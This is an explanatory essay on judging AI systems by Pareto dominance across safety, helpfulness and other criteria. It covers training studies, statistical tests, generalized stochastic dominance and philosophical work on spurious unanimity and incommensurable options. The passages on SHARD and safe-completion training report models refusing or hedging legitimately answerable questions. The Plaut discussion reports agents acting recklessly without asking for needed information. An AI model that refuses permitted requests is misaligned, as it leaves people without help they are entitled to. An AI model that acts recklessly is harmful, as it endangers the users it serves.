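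The change in scores on the Metformin task is typical. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed the new dose and scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Most people would prefer the second response, and its total is higher, but under the strict Pareto rule neither response dominates the other because the second scored lower on helpfulness.

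An R² of 0.77 with a downward slope corresponds to a correlation of about −0.88. If the changes were normally distributed, then by the formula above, one version would still dominate the other in about 16% of pairs of trained versions of the same model. So dominance can occur even when the trade-off is strong, though some of the dominant versions would lead by very little, and random error in the scores could account for those leads.

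The tasks don't force the trade-off. An agent that uses its tools to find a safe approach and then acts typically scores 3 on both criteria, and the training data contained transcripts of this kind from models such as GPT-5.1, but the four models didn't learn the behaviour. Plaut leaves open whether the cause is DPO, too little data or some deeper interaction between safety and helpfulness. Too little data is a plausible cause, since the two datasets for joint training had 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, while those for a single criterion had between 10,151 and 13,380. Plaut partly made up for the difference by going through the smaller sets three times in training.

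The experiment covers one benchmark, one training method and models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, none of them near the state of the art. Plaut also trained only a small set of added weights in each model and didn't try methods designed for several objectives. His result is good evidence that ordinary preference training can move a small model along a trade-off without improving both scores, but much weaker evidence about what larger models or other methods can do.

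Dominance is more common in his scores for models that he had not trained. These scores cover 28 configurations, some of which are the same model run with or without a reasoning mode. GPT-5.1 dominates 19 of the other 27 when Qwen 3 32B is the scorer, and GPT-5 dominates 26 when GPT-5 mini is the scorer. The non-dominated set has four members under the Qwen scorer and two under GPT-5 mini, and only GPT-5 belongs to both. With independent scores, one would expect about four members. GPT-5 mini may overrate models from its own family, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were also non-dominated under the Qwen scorer. An agency that compares models from different developers or generations therefore has a better chance of finding a dominating one than a developer who retrains a single small model.

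### Dominance and a better front

Other researchers claim to have improved the trade-off with a method that either dominates a named baseline or has a better front. A better front means that when the developer varies the weights, the new method's results mostly lie beyond the old method's.

A method with a better Pareto front may not dominate at a particular setting. Suppose an old method scores (92, 20) on safety and helpfulness when the developer stresses safety, and (70, 50) when she stresses helpfulness. A new method scores (90, 45) and (72, 60) at the same settings. The new front looks better, and the new method dominates when she stresses helpfulness. But when she stresses safety, switching to the new method loses 2 points of safety and gains 25 of helpfulness, so whether she should switch depends on how she weights the two.

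*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, a method that mainly improves the front. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and each objective's gradient gives the direction in which that objective changes fastest. A common approach averages the gradients using the developer's weights. When the gradients point in opposing directions, the average step may help one objective and hurt the other. RACO starts from the average and looks nearby for a step that does more for whichever objective would gain least. This correction can go too far in favour of an objective the developer cares little about, so RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at its weight.

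Chen and colleagues compared RACO with two other methods, AMoPO and plain weighting of the DPO losses. In one test, they trained models to write summaries that were both good and short. People had judged which of two summaries was better, and the shorter one counted as more concise. In 60% of the 92,858 pairs, people preferred the longer summary. RACO had the outermost front at all the weights tested. In a second test, on quality and faithfulness to the source, they claim that RACO dominates at the ends of the front, where the weights are most unequal.

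For harmlessness and helpfulness, RACO's reported front was better than the baselines', but RACO did not dominate them in general. When harmlessness had most of the weight, RACO was slightly less harmless than the baselines and much more helpful, so neither dominated the other. When GPT-5.1 was asked to pick the better response, with priority to harmlessness, it preferred RACO's in most comparisons but in fewer than half for some models and weights.

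RACO's mathematical guarantee is only local. If training converges, it reaches a point where, to a first approximation, no small change in the parameters would improve all the objectives at once. A better model may still exist further away. The objectives in the theorem are also training losses, which may not track how harmless or helpful people find the answers.

*SHARD*, by contrast, comes close to dominating a specific baseline, the model's original responses. Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observe that models often refuse sensitive questions, or answer with generic warnings, when part of the question could be answered safely. In their method, the model rewrites the user's prompt to keep the legitimate need and remove the harmful details, then revises its original response using the new prompt. The researchers then train the model on the revised responses that a judge model rated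 more helpful.

They tested the rewriting step, without the training, on seven models and two sets of sensitive prompts. The judge found the revised responses more helpful on balance for six of the models. For Qwen3.5 27B on the DoNotAnswer benchmark, it preferred the revised response in 70.1% of cases and the original in 3.7%. The exception was Mistral 7B, whose original responses were preferred for helpfulness by 55.2% to 22.9% on DoNotAnswer. The judge rated the two responses equally harmless in more than 90% of cases for every model, and in nearly all cases for most.

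For most of the models, SHARD's revised responses were more helpful overall and about equally harmless. The claim of equal harmlessness depends on ties, which also occur when the judge misses small differences in harm. Manoranjan and colleagues checked the judge against human majorities on 50 comparisons and found agreement of 81.6% on harmlessness and 75.5% on helpfulness. The overall claim is also about averages. If each prompt is a separate criterion, the revised responses don't dominate the originals, since for Llama 3.1 8B the judge preferred the original in 37.2% of the DoNotAnswer cases.

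Such an improvement is easier when the starting policy is poor. A policy that refuses to give harmless information can be made more helpful without becoming less safe. Plaut's agents, by contrast, were helpful but reckless, and asking for more information made them safer but delayed the task.

OpenAI's safe-completion training is also meant to replace needless refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) says that earlier training taught models to classify a request and then either comply fully or refuse. Safe-completion training instead rewards the model for being as helpful as it can while keeping its output safe. The paper reports that this made models both more helpful than models trained to refuse and safer, especially on questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. It therefore claims, based on OpenAI's own measurements, that safe-completion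 training dominates refusal training on these two criteria. The paper's controlled experiments are better evidence for the effect of the training than a comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier model o3, because those two models also differ in other ways.

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, leave the models unchanged and choose between them. One model pursues the main objective, such as helpfulness, and a more cautious model or a human expert acts as guardian. A threshold determines which cases go to the guardian, and they set it from sample data so that the expected rate of violations stays below a limit the user chooses. Changing the limit traces out a front, which they claim is better than sending cases to the two models at random at the same cost. A typical setting won't dominate either model, because it is less cautious than the guardian and less helpful than the main model.

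### Training on dominance relations

The methods described so far use weights or an overall judgement of which response is better. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, use dominance as the training signal instead. Their method, POLPO, applies when a computer can check a response against several requirements, such as the tests a program has to pass.

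Suppose a model writes three programs, each run on the same three tests. Program 1 passes the first two tests, program 2 passes only the third, and program 3 passes only the first. Program 1 dominates program 3, and program 2 conflicts with both. A reward for passing every test would treat all three as equal failures. A reward for the number of tests passed would put program 1 above program 2, even though program 2 passes a test that program 1 fails.

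POLPO gives each program a score sᵢ that rises as the model becomes more likely to write it, compared with a fixed reference model. A standard formula, the Plackett–Luce model, turns the scores into a probability for each of the six possible rankings. Three of them put program 1 above program 3, and training increases their combined probability, which is

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₃)).

Program 2's score no longer appears, so POLPO makes program 1 more likely relative to program 3 without ranking program 2. It leaves conflicting programs unranked rather than pushing their scores together, which would treat them as ties. Other developers have an AI judge settle such conflicts, as a later section discusses.

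The drawback is that the model learns nothing from a group of responses if none of them dominates another. Yamashita and colleagues found that this was rare when the responses differed in which checks they passed. They examined 375 groups of eight responses to mathematical problems with added instructions, such as a required format. Before training, 75.2% of the groups contained at least one case of dominance. In another 23.5%, all eight responses passed the same checks, and only 1.3% contained differences without any dominance.

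Pass/fail scoring helps explain why dominance was so common. On five independent checks, each with an even chance of a pass, one of two responses dominates the other 41% of the time, compared with 6.25% for five criteria without ties. Ties make dominance easier because a response that matches another on four checks can dominate it by doing better on the fifth. A group of eight responses also contains 28 pairs, and dominance in any one of them is enough for the group to count.

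A simple programming exercise shows what can go wrong when the reward is the share of inputs a program handles correctly. The model had to complete a short program so that it gave the right output for 60 inputs. POLPO reached a 90% chance of producing a fully correct program in all five runs on each of three versions of the exercise. With the share-of-inputs reward, GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, reached that level in three, three and one of the five runs. In the hardest version, partway through training, GRPO's programs were right on 98.07% of inputs on average but almost never on the number 33, where two of the exercise's rules overlap. POLPO's programs handled 33 correctly 99.28% of the time.

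The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. Two models were trained on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The larger model completely solved 67.9% of the test problems when trained with POLPO and 66.6% when trained with GRPO using the better of two rewards. The corresponding figures for the smaller model were 44.7% and 42.5%.

Training a model on dominance doesn't ensure that it dominates its rivals. On the mathematical problems, with reasoning mode turned off, the model trained with POLPO followed all the added instructions 81.4% of the time and gave the right answer 26.9% of the time. A version trained with GRPO and rewarded only for complete success scored 55.7% and 31.4%, so neither dominates the other. The POLPO version did both at once 21.4% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the GRPO version.

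Yamashita and colleagues didn't test POLPO on safety, where Pareto dominance can be less useful than it is for programs. A single program can usually pass all its tests, so moving from a dominated program to one that dominates it can lead towards a program that passes them all. But when the safest response to a request is less helpful than another, no response is best on both criteria. POLPO could still teach a model to avoid responses that are worse on both, but it would give no guidance on how much helpfulness to trade for safety.

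## Dominance when scores are uncertain

A measured score is an estimate, because the agency tests an assistant on a sample of questions but wants to know how it would do on all the questions people might ask. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) defines a model's *population evaluation profile* as the list of its expected scores, one per criterion, over the population from which the test items come. Whether B dominates A depends on their population profiles, and B can appear to dominate A on measured scores when it does not.

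Suppose two policies are equally good on three criteria, and the errors in their measured scores are independent and never produce a tie. One policy will then appear to dominate the other 25% of the time, the same rate as for two policies with random scores. Testing more items doesn't lower this rate, because the measured gaps shrink but each still favors one policy or the other.

Chance dominance is more common when errors on different criteria are positively correlated. If the agency marks the same answers for safety, usefulness and privacy, a policy that happens to get easy questions may do better on all three. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between criteria, one of two equally good policies appears to dominate the other in half of comparisons.

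### How solid is B's lead over A?

Suppose each score in the agency's table is the percentage of 500 test items that a policy passed, with separate, independent items for each policy and criterion. If the two policies pass shares p and q of n items each, the standard error of the gap between them is

√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n).

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap.

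| Criterion | B's lead over A | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2 | 1.8 | −1.5 to 5.5 |
| Usefulness | 5 | 3.1 | −1.0 to 11.0 |
| Privacy | 0 | 2.9 | −5.7 to 5.7 |

All three intervals include zero, so neither of B's leads is statistically significant at the usual 5% two-sided level. Leads of the same size would be significant with about 720 items per policy for usefulness and 1,570 for safety.

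A remedy that takes less work is to give both policies the same items. A question that is hard for A is usually hard for B too, so part of the error cancels out. If their results on the same item correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference in usefulness falls to 2.2 points, and B's 5-point lead is significant. For safety it falls to 1.3 points, which is still too large for a 2-point lead to be significant.

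Noise can also hide real dominance. Suppose the scores in the table are the true scores, so that B dominates A. If the agency repeated the test with 500 new items per policy and criterion, B would match or beat A on all three criteria only about 43% of the time. The main reason is that A and B have the same true privacy score. They will seldom pass exactly the same number of privacy items, and either is about equally likely to pass more.

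### Testing a claim of dominance

To support the claim that B dominates A, the agency can test for *non-inferiority* on every criterion and for *superiority* on at least one:

1. Before seeing the scores, it chooses a margin for each criterion, which is the largest loss it is willing to disregard.
2. B passes the non-inferiority test on a criterion if the whole confidence interval for its lead lies above minus the margin.
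3. B passes the superiority test on a criterion if the whole interval lies above zero.

With a margin of 3 points on every criterion, B passes the non-inferiority tests on safety and usefulness, where the intervals have lower bounds of −1.5 and −1.0. It fails on privacy, where the true loss could be as large as 5.7 points. It also fails every superiority test. The agency therefore can't yet claim that B dominates A, even allowing for the margins.

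Every non-inferiority test must pass because, under the Pareto rule, a gain on one criterion can't make up for a loss on another. If the privacy test fails, a clear lead on usefulness doesn't help. This requirement also limits false claims, because if B is truly worse than the margin allows on some criterion, it has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that test, and therefore of passing them all. Superiority has to be shown on only one criterion, so testing all three raises the chance of a false positive. The agency should either name the criterion in advance or apply a stricter significance level to each superiority test.

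Adding criteria makes dominance rarer. It also makes real dominance harder to establish, because a policy must pass the test on every criterion. If a policy that is good enough on every criterion has an 80% chance of passing each non-inferiority test, and the tests are independent, it passes all of them 51% of the time with three criteria and 11% of the time with ten.

Setting the margin to zero wouldn't solve the agency's problem, because the non-inferiority test would then be the same as the superiority test, and a policy exactly equal to its rival would pass only 2.5% of the time. More data wouldn't raise that rate, since the confidence interval for the difference would narrow around zero without moving to one side. A non-significant difference doesn't establish equality either. With only twenty items per policy, even a large difference could fail to reach significance.

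Sometimes the agency can establish equality without a test. If the privacy score depends only on how the system stores and deletes records, and A and B use the same storage system, their privacy scores are equal.

#### The value judgement in the margin

A margin of 3 points on safety means accepting up to three more unsafe answers per hundred. Statistics can't determine whether that loss is negligible, and the people who receive the unsafe answers may disagree with the agency. The strict Pareto rule lets the agency avoid saying how much usefulness it would give up for safety, but testing the rule's verdicts still requires a more limited judgement about which losses are too small to count.

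Smaller margins require more test items, so cost will tend to push agencies toward larger ones. If A and B again score 70 on privacy, the agency needs about 1,800 items per policy to rule out a loss of 3 points and about 16,000 to rule out a loss of 1 point. If the margin were 6 points, B would pass with the 500 items the agency already has. An agency that chose the margin after seeing the scores could therefore decide whether B passes.

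Allowing a margin also makes dominance intransitive. Five successive updates that each lose 2 points of safety can all pass with a margin of 3, even though the last version is 10 points less safe than the original. The agency should therefore compare each update with a fixed earlier version as well as with the version it replaces. Error is a particular problem when comparing groups of people, where samples may be small and an audit's recommendation can change between reruns, as later sections discuss.

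#### Policies that act on uncertain scores

Errors matter in another way when a policy itself uses predicted scores. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, study policies that select people or items according to their expected contributions to profit, p, and welfare, w. With exact scores, the best policy for a given weight α between 0 and 1 selects everyone for whom

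(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0.

The best front attainable with predicted scores lies on or below the exact one, so at any given level of profit it provides no more welfare. Rolf and colleagues also show that putting predictions straight into this formula lowers the weighted total by at most (1 − α) times the average absolute error in predicted profit plus α times the average absolute error in predicted welfare. If those errors average 4 and 10 points and α is 0.5, the loss is at most 7 points per person considered. A policy may therefore be non-dominated among those that rely on current predictions and still score lower on both objectives than one that uses better predictions.

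### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Tests of average scores are meaningful only if the scores can sensibly be averaged. This may not be true of a reader's ratings from 1 to 5, because the step from 1 to 2 may not be worth the same as the step from 4 to 5. An average also does not show how often a policy does very badly.

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem of ranking classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, on several criteria and data sets. On a single data set, each of two classifiers may be better on some criterion. One may also win on every criterion on one data set but lose on some criterion on another, and a different sample of data sets may rank them differently. Researchers often average each classifier's ranks over the data sets, but the paper cites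 work showing that adding a new classifier can then reverse the order of two old ones.

*Generalized stochastic dominance* (GSD) avoids averaging ranks. For policies, it works as follows:

1. Record each policy's score vector on each test item or data set.
2. Decide which criteria have a meaningful unit and which have only an order. The share of correct answers has a unit, while "fast, medium, slow" has only an order.
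3. Use the order information. One score vector is at least as good as another if it is at least as high on every criterion.
4. Use the scale information. One improvement is worth at least as much as another if it is at least as large on every criterion with a unit and, on every other criterion, starts no higher and ends no lower.
5. Consider every utility function, meaning every way of giving each score vector a single value, that agrees with steps 3 and 4.
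6. Policy x GSD-dominates policy y if x's average utility is at least as high as y's under all of these functions. The dominance is strict if y doesn't also GSD-dominate x.

The functions in step 5 can weight the criteria very differently, so nobody has to choose the weights. If which policy has the higher average depends on the function, GSD leaves the policies unranked.

For example, policy X might resolve 90% of cases in one test and 50% in another, while policy Y resolves 60% in both, and readers rate the clarity of both policies as "good" in both tests. Order alone doesn't rank the policies, because X has both the highest and the lowest resolution rate. But the difference between 60% and 90% is larger than the difference between 50% and 60%, so every utility function that agrees with the scale information gives X the higher average utility.

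Treating a criterion as having a unit assumes that a gain of 10 points is equally valuable wherever it starts, so a very low score gets no extra weight. An agency that fears rare disasters might therefore use only the order of its safety scores. GSD would then rank fewer pairs, because each ranking would have to hold under more utility functions.

The 2023 version also has an adjustable threshold, which excludes functions that give some improvements almost no value. Raising the threshold makes dominance easier to obtain, because it then has to hold for fewer functions. Like a non-inferiority margin, the threshold needs a justification from outside the data.

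### What the GSD-front adds

*Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) defines the GSD-front as the set of classifiers that no other classifier strictly GSD-dominates. The paper's example has three classifiers, each scored on accuracy and training speed on four equally likely data sets.

| Data set | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70%, slow | 75%, slow | 99%, slow |
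| 2 | 80%, medium | 85%, fast | 91%, fast |
| 3 | 90%, fast | 91%, fast | 85%, fast |
| 4 | 95%, slow | 96%, slow | 75%, slow |

For their Pareto front, one classifier dominates another only if it is at least as good on every criterion on every data set. C2 dominates C1, but neither C2 nor C3 dominates the other, so both are in the front. GSD ignores which data set produced which result. C3's results in reverse order match C2's, except that C3 has 99% where C2 has 96%. C3 therefore GSD-dominates C2 and is the only member of the GSD-front.

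This is reasonable if the data sets are interchangeable samples of future work, but not if each represents a different group of people. C3's accuracy is 21 points lower than C2's on data set 4, and the people represented there gain nothing from C3's success on data set 1.

Every classifier in the GSD-front is also in the Pareto front, but the GSD-front can be much smaller. The same paper compares seven classifiers on 80 data sets from OpenML, a public platform, using accuracy, training time and prediction time. Pareto dominance would require one classifier to match or beat another in all 240 comparisons. All seven were in the Pareto front, but only random forest, a decision tree and k-nearest neighbours were in the GSD-front computed from the sample. The decision tree GSD-dominated the other four classifiers.

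These results describe the 80 data sets, but the paper also provides a test for drawing conclusions about the population they come from. The test starts from the hypothesis that at least one rival GSD-dominates the classifier of interest, and rejects it only if separate tests against each rival all reject. Each separate test compares the smallest average utility gap between the two classifiers under any compatible utility function with the gaps produced by randomly reassigning results between them.

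A significant result therefore shows that a classifier belongs in the front, but not that it dominates any other classifier. For a support vector machine, another common classifier, the test gave a significant result against four of the six other classifiers. The conclusion would still hold if up to 7 of the 80 data sets came from an unknown source unlike the rest. An agency could use such a test to decide whether to keep a policy on its shortlist, but it would need other evidence to justify replacing one policy with another.

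#### An application to generated text

Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, used GSD to test whether human writing still had advantages over a language model's. They compared six continuations of each of 50 prompts from two collections, WikiText and Wikinews. One continuation was the original human text, and Qwen 2.5 7B generated the other five, each with a different decoding strategy, which is a rule for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities.

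Each continuation received three scores. One was Q*Text, an automatic measure that combines coherence, diversity and predictability. The other two were ratings from 1 to 5 by two of the paper's authors, who didn't know where each text came from. The researchers treated Q*Text as having a unit but used only the order of the ratings.

At the 5% level, all five pairwise tests rejected the hypothesis that a decoding strategy GSD-dominates human text, so human text belonged in the GSD-front. This doesn't show that human text was better than the model's text, since a large enough advantage on one criterion can keep an option in the front.

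The evidence is also fragile. In four of the five comparisons, the result holds only if at most one of the 50 prompts departs from the sampling assumptions. Garces Arias and colleagues warn that their own expertise may have affected the ratings. Results from a model with 7 billion parameters are also weak evidence about the strongest current models. The study is more useful as a demonstration of how to combine ratings with automatic scores without deciding how much of one is worth how much of the other.

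Many papers omit such testing. Garces Arias and colleagues found that the share of text-generation papers using statistical inference fell from 32.6% in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) introduces one alternative, a statistic for "almost" stochastic dominance. "Almost" dominance allows small violations, so someone again has to decide how large a violation to accept.

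### Dominance in every state and dominance on average

Even if the agency measured every score perfectly, it might not know the conditions in which it will use the assistant. A *state of the world* is one complete way the relevant uncertainty could turn out. Policy x *statewise dominates* policy y if x is at least as good on every criterion in every state, and better on at least one criterion in at least one state. Policy x dominates y in *expected scores* if x's probability-weighted average score is at least as high as y's on every criterion and higher on at least one.

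Suppose B scores (92, 65, 70) on safety, usefulness and privacy whether or not demand surges. A new policy, G, scores (95, 75, 80) in normal times but (60, 60, 60) in a surge, when it starts to cut corners. Neither policy statewise dominates the other. If the probability of a surge is 5%, G's expected scores are about (93, 74, 79), so G dominates B on average. If the probability is 10%, G's expected safety is 91.5, below B's 92, so neither policy dominates on average.

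G dominates B in expected scores as long as the probability of a surge is below about 8.6%. Someone who thinks the probability is 4% and someone who thinks it is 12% will disagree about whether G dominates B, even if they both accept all the scores. Statewise dominance doesn't depend on these probabilities. If every possible state has a positive probability, statewise dominance also guarantees dominance in expected scores.

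Dominance in every state is much rarer than dominance on average, however, because each combination of a state and a criterion acts as a separate criterion. Leike and Hutter's theorem is an extreme case, in which even an agent that does nothing is Pareto optimal. Dominance on average is less reliable because, as in the food-and-water example, a policy can average well on two criteria without ever doing well on both at once. A later section discusses lotteries over options that are neither better than, worse than nor equal to each other.

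### When people agree for opposite reasons

If the coordinates represent people rather than criteria, those people can assign different probabilities to events as well as have different interests. Suppose an AI system allocates a fixed number of caseworker appointments, and a proposed policy would make the allocation depend on whether a tax reform passes (event S). Compared with no change, group 1 gains 10 points and group 2 loses 10 if S occurs, and the reverse happens if it doesn't.

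Group 1 thinks S has a probability of 0.8, and group 2 thinks it is 0.2. Each group expects to gain

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points,

so both prefer the policy to no change. But if they shared a single probability p, group 1 would expect 20p − 10 and group 2 would expect 10 − 20p. These add up to zero, so they can't both be positive. Whatever happens, one group will gain 10 points and the other will lose 10.

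In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls agreement of this kind *spurious unanimity*. His main example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, modern neighbour. Some people in the poorer country want to end the old way of life and expect the bridge to do so. The rest want to preserve it and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation is willing to pay for it, but Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build.

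His formal version has two outcomes, c and c′, and an event E. Act a leads to c if E occurs and to c′ otherwise, and act b does the reverse. If person i gives E the probability Pᵢ and the outcomes the utilities Uᵢ, that person's expected gain from a over b is

(2Pᵢ − 1)(Uᵢ(c) − Uᵢ(c′)).

Person 1 thinks E is more likely than not and prefers c to c′, so both factors are positive. Person 2 thinks E is less likely than not and prefers c′ to c, so both factors are negative. The product is positive for both people, so they agree even though they disagree about how likely E is and whether c is better than c′.

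*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of an amendment whose supporters and opponents each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side. Both groups therefore welcome a two-thirds majority rule, although at least one of them must be wrong about the voters.

#### Should an agency follow such agreement?

Mongin argues against following the Pareto principle when people prefer the same policy because of conflicting beliefs or values. In his view, an agency needs reasons for its choice, and a preference is not a reason by itself. The reasons lie in people's beliefs and values. When these conflict, the agency can't adopt them all, and the Pareto principle gives no way to choose among them. The agency may still choose the policy, but only because it has decided that one side is right.

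Following the agreement can be defended on democratic grounds, since the agency seems to have no standing to refuse a policy that everyone affected wants. Mongin replies that this argument supports respecting unanimous decisions, not unanimous preferences. People sometimes vote strategically for an option they don't prefer, and the result can still be legitimate, so a vote's authority doesn't come from showing that the option is best for everyone.

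People's preferences can be a poor guide to their own welfare. As Mongin points out, someone can prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better for them on the whole. In the appointments case, the preferences also rest on forecasts that can't both be right.

The democratic defence still has some force. If each group knows why the other supports the policy and both still vote for it, they have knowingly made a bet, and the agency may have good reason to respect that. But the agency can't cite a survey in which both groups favour the policy as evidence that both will benefit.

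Mongin extends his objection to cases without uncertainty. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. Cynics want only the first effect and sentimentalists want only the second, but each group thinks its gain outweighs its loss. Mongin would discount this agreement too. His objection seems less convincing here than in the appointments case, where one group is sure to lose. With the bridge, each group gets exactly what it expects and considers the result an improvement.

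#### Limiting the principle

Besides allowing spurious unanimity, uncertainty can make it impossible to respect every unanimous preference without some form of dictatorship. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recalls an older result that this happens when people maximise expected utility but have different beliefs, and the social ranking must also maximise expected utility. In Mongin's account, dictatorship here means that the ranking adopts one person's probabilities or utilities. The paper proves that a similar impossibility remains even when the social ranking can treat beliefs more flexibly.

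The "ex post" school of welfare economists responds by applying the Pareto principle only to final outcomes and letting the decision-maker supply the probabilities. Mongin notes that the school doesn't explain how to choose those probabilities. He also sees merit in the objection that no outcome is final, since each has uncertain effects of its own.

Another possibility is to follow unanimity only when people share the relevant tastes, a condition that *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) calls Common-Taste Pareto. This excludes the appointments case. If two people with the same utilities both expect a policy to do good, they would also expect it to do good under any average of their probabilities, so their agreement doesn't depend on their disagreement about the facts.

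Yet even people who share tastes and reason well can agree on something false if each has private information. In an example of Mongin's, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains few white ones, say 5%, look at it in secret and put it back. Somebody then asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is likely to be even. A person who drew white thinks the other probably didn't, and so says no. If both say no, both must have drawn white, and the number is certainly even. An observer should therefore conclude the opposite of what they both say. The problem disappears once they hear each other's answers, because each can then work out what the other drew.

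The reliability of the experts consulted matters too. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) considers a decision-maker whose experts all value an option at 100 but disagree about the probabilities behind that value. She may doubt the consensus and choose something safer, though following it is more plausible if she trusts the experts.

An agency can test an apparent agreement by asking both groups for their reasons, sharing each group's reasons with the other, and then recalculating everyone's expected gain across the range of probabilities it considers reasonable. In the original appointments case, no single probability gives both groups an expected gain. If the losing group lost only 2 points, group 1 would expect 12p − 2 and group 2 would expect 10 − 12p. Both values would be positive for any p between 1/6 and 5/6, a range that includes 0.2 and 0.8. The groups would still disagree about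 the reform, but the case for the policy would no longer depend on that disagreement.

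## Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Better measurement can't settle every choice between policies. Suppose the agency knows the exact scores of B (92, 65, 70) and C (80, 85, 70) on safety, usefulness and privacy. It still has to decide whether 12 points of safety matter more than 20 points of usefulness. Its staff may conclude that neither policy is better and that the two aren't equally good. Philosophers call such options *incommensurable*.

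The word "incommensurable" has an older meaning in geometry, as Andersson and Herlitz explain in *Value Incommensurability*. The Pythagoreans discovered that no unit fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. The diagonal is still longer than the side, so two things can be ranked even if they lack a common unit. The philosopher Ruth Chang reserves "incommensurable" for the lack of a common unit, while Joseph Raz treats it as a synonym of "incomparable". Andersson and Herlitz use it more broadly, for any two options that aren't equally good when neither is determinately better.

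### Conflict without incommensurability

Three claims about B and C are easy to confuse: that safety and usefulness are different kinds of good, that B and C conflict, and that B and C are incommensurable.

Options can be easy to compare even when the criteria differ in kind. Safety and usefulness are different kinds of criteria, but the agency can easily compare policies A and B because B is better on both.

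One policy can be clearly better overall even when each leads on a different criterion. Suppose policy F scores (30, 66, 70). It is one point more useful than B but 62 points less safe, so neither dominates, yet hardly anyone would hesitate to choose B. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives a starker example, a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better in some respect, so both are Pareto optimal.

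Conflicting options can also be equally good. Wang imagines a choice between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges. Neither bundle dominates, but one consumer may prefer the first, another may be indifferent, and a third may neither have a preference nor be indifferent. The bundles are incommensurable only for the third consumer, although apples and oranges differ in the same way for all three.

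If the agency's criteria meet the conditions for following dominance, however, incommensurable policies must conflict, because a policy that dominates another is better than it. The agency can therefore look for incommensurable pairs among the eight conflicting pairs in its table, but it can't identify them from the scores alone.

### The small-improvement test

Raz proposed a test in 1986. Let B+ be a version of B that scores one point higher on safety, (93, 65, 70), and suppose the agency accepts three judgements:

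1. Neither B nor C is better than the other.
2. B+ is better than B.
3. B+ is not better than C.

If B and C were equally good, anything better than B would also be better than C. B+ is better than B, by the second judgement, so it would also be better than C, which contradicts the third. So B and C are not equally good, and since neither is better than the other, they are incommensurable.

Andersson and Herlitz apply the argument to a choice between a week in Iceland and a week in Seoul. A traveller who finds neither trip better will probably still find neither better if the airline improves the meal on the flight to Iceland. Jean-Paul Sartre gives a more serious example, a student of his who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. A slightly larger contribution to the war effort would not have settled the matter for him.

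The agency must apply the test to its overall judgement, not to the strict Pareto rule. The rule doesn't rank F against B, even if F gains a point of safety. If the lack of a Pareto ranking were enough for the first and third judgements, the test would classify F and B as incommensurable, even though B is clearly better.

The agency also has to keep the same purpose in mind throughout. Chang calls the respect in which one compares two things the *covering consideration*. If an official thinks about busy offices when comparing B with C, and about vulnerable claimants when comparing B+ with C, her answers don't show that the policies are incommensurable in either respect, because she has used two different covering considerations.

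Even with a fixed purpose, the first and third judgements are open to doubt. The staff may only have failed to find that B+ is better than C, which is different from finding that it isn't better. Philosophers disagree about which of the two has happened.

### Accounts of what the test detects

The epistemic view is that either one policy is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which. Someone who can't tell by lifting which of two heavy boxes weighs more usually still can't tell after adding a gram to one. It doesn't follow that the boxes have no order by weight. In the same way, B+ might be better than C even if nobody can tell.

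Wang calls this a minority position. He replies that Sartre's student would have found the choice hard even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. A defender can answer that the student still didn't know how much each consideration counts, which he couldn't have learned from more facts about the outcomes. But this answer commits the defender to an exact exchange rate between the considerations. For B and C, the rate would have to be above, below or exactly 5/3 points of usefulness per point of safety, and it is hard to say what would make one figure correct.

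Raz accepts these judgements as they stand, holding that the options are incomparable and that there is no exchange rate to discover. Incomparability needs no special theory if people value several things that don't reduce to one another. Andersson and Herlitz argue that anyone who thinks such values always yield a ranking bears the burden of proof. Raz adds that some relationships depend on refusing to compare. In his view, a person who would consider selling time with a spouse for money has already misunderstood the marriage.

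But if B and C are simply incomparable, it is puzzling that a bad enough version of C is comparable with B. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being *on a par*. Her chaining argument works like this for the two assistants:

1. Lower C's usefulness from 85 to 65. B dominates the result, (80, 65, 70), so the two are comparable.
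2. Raise the usefulness again, one point at a time. Chang's premise is that such a small change on one dimension can't make a comparable pair incomparable.
3. After twenty steps the policy is C again, so C is comparable with B.
4. By the small-improvement test, C is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good. It must therefore stand in some other relation to B.

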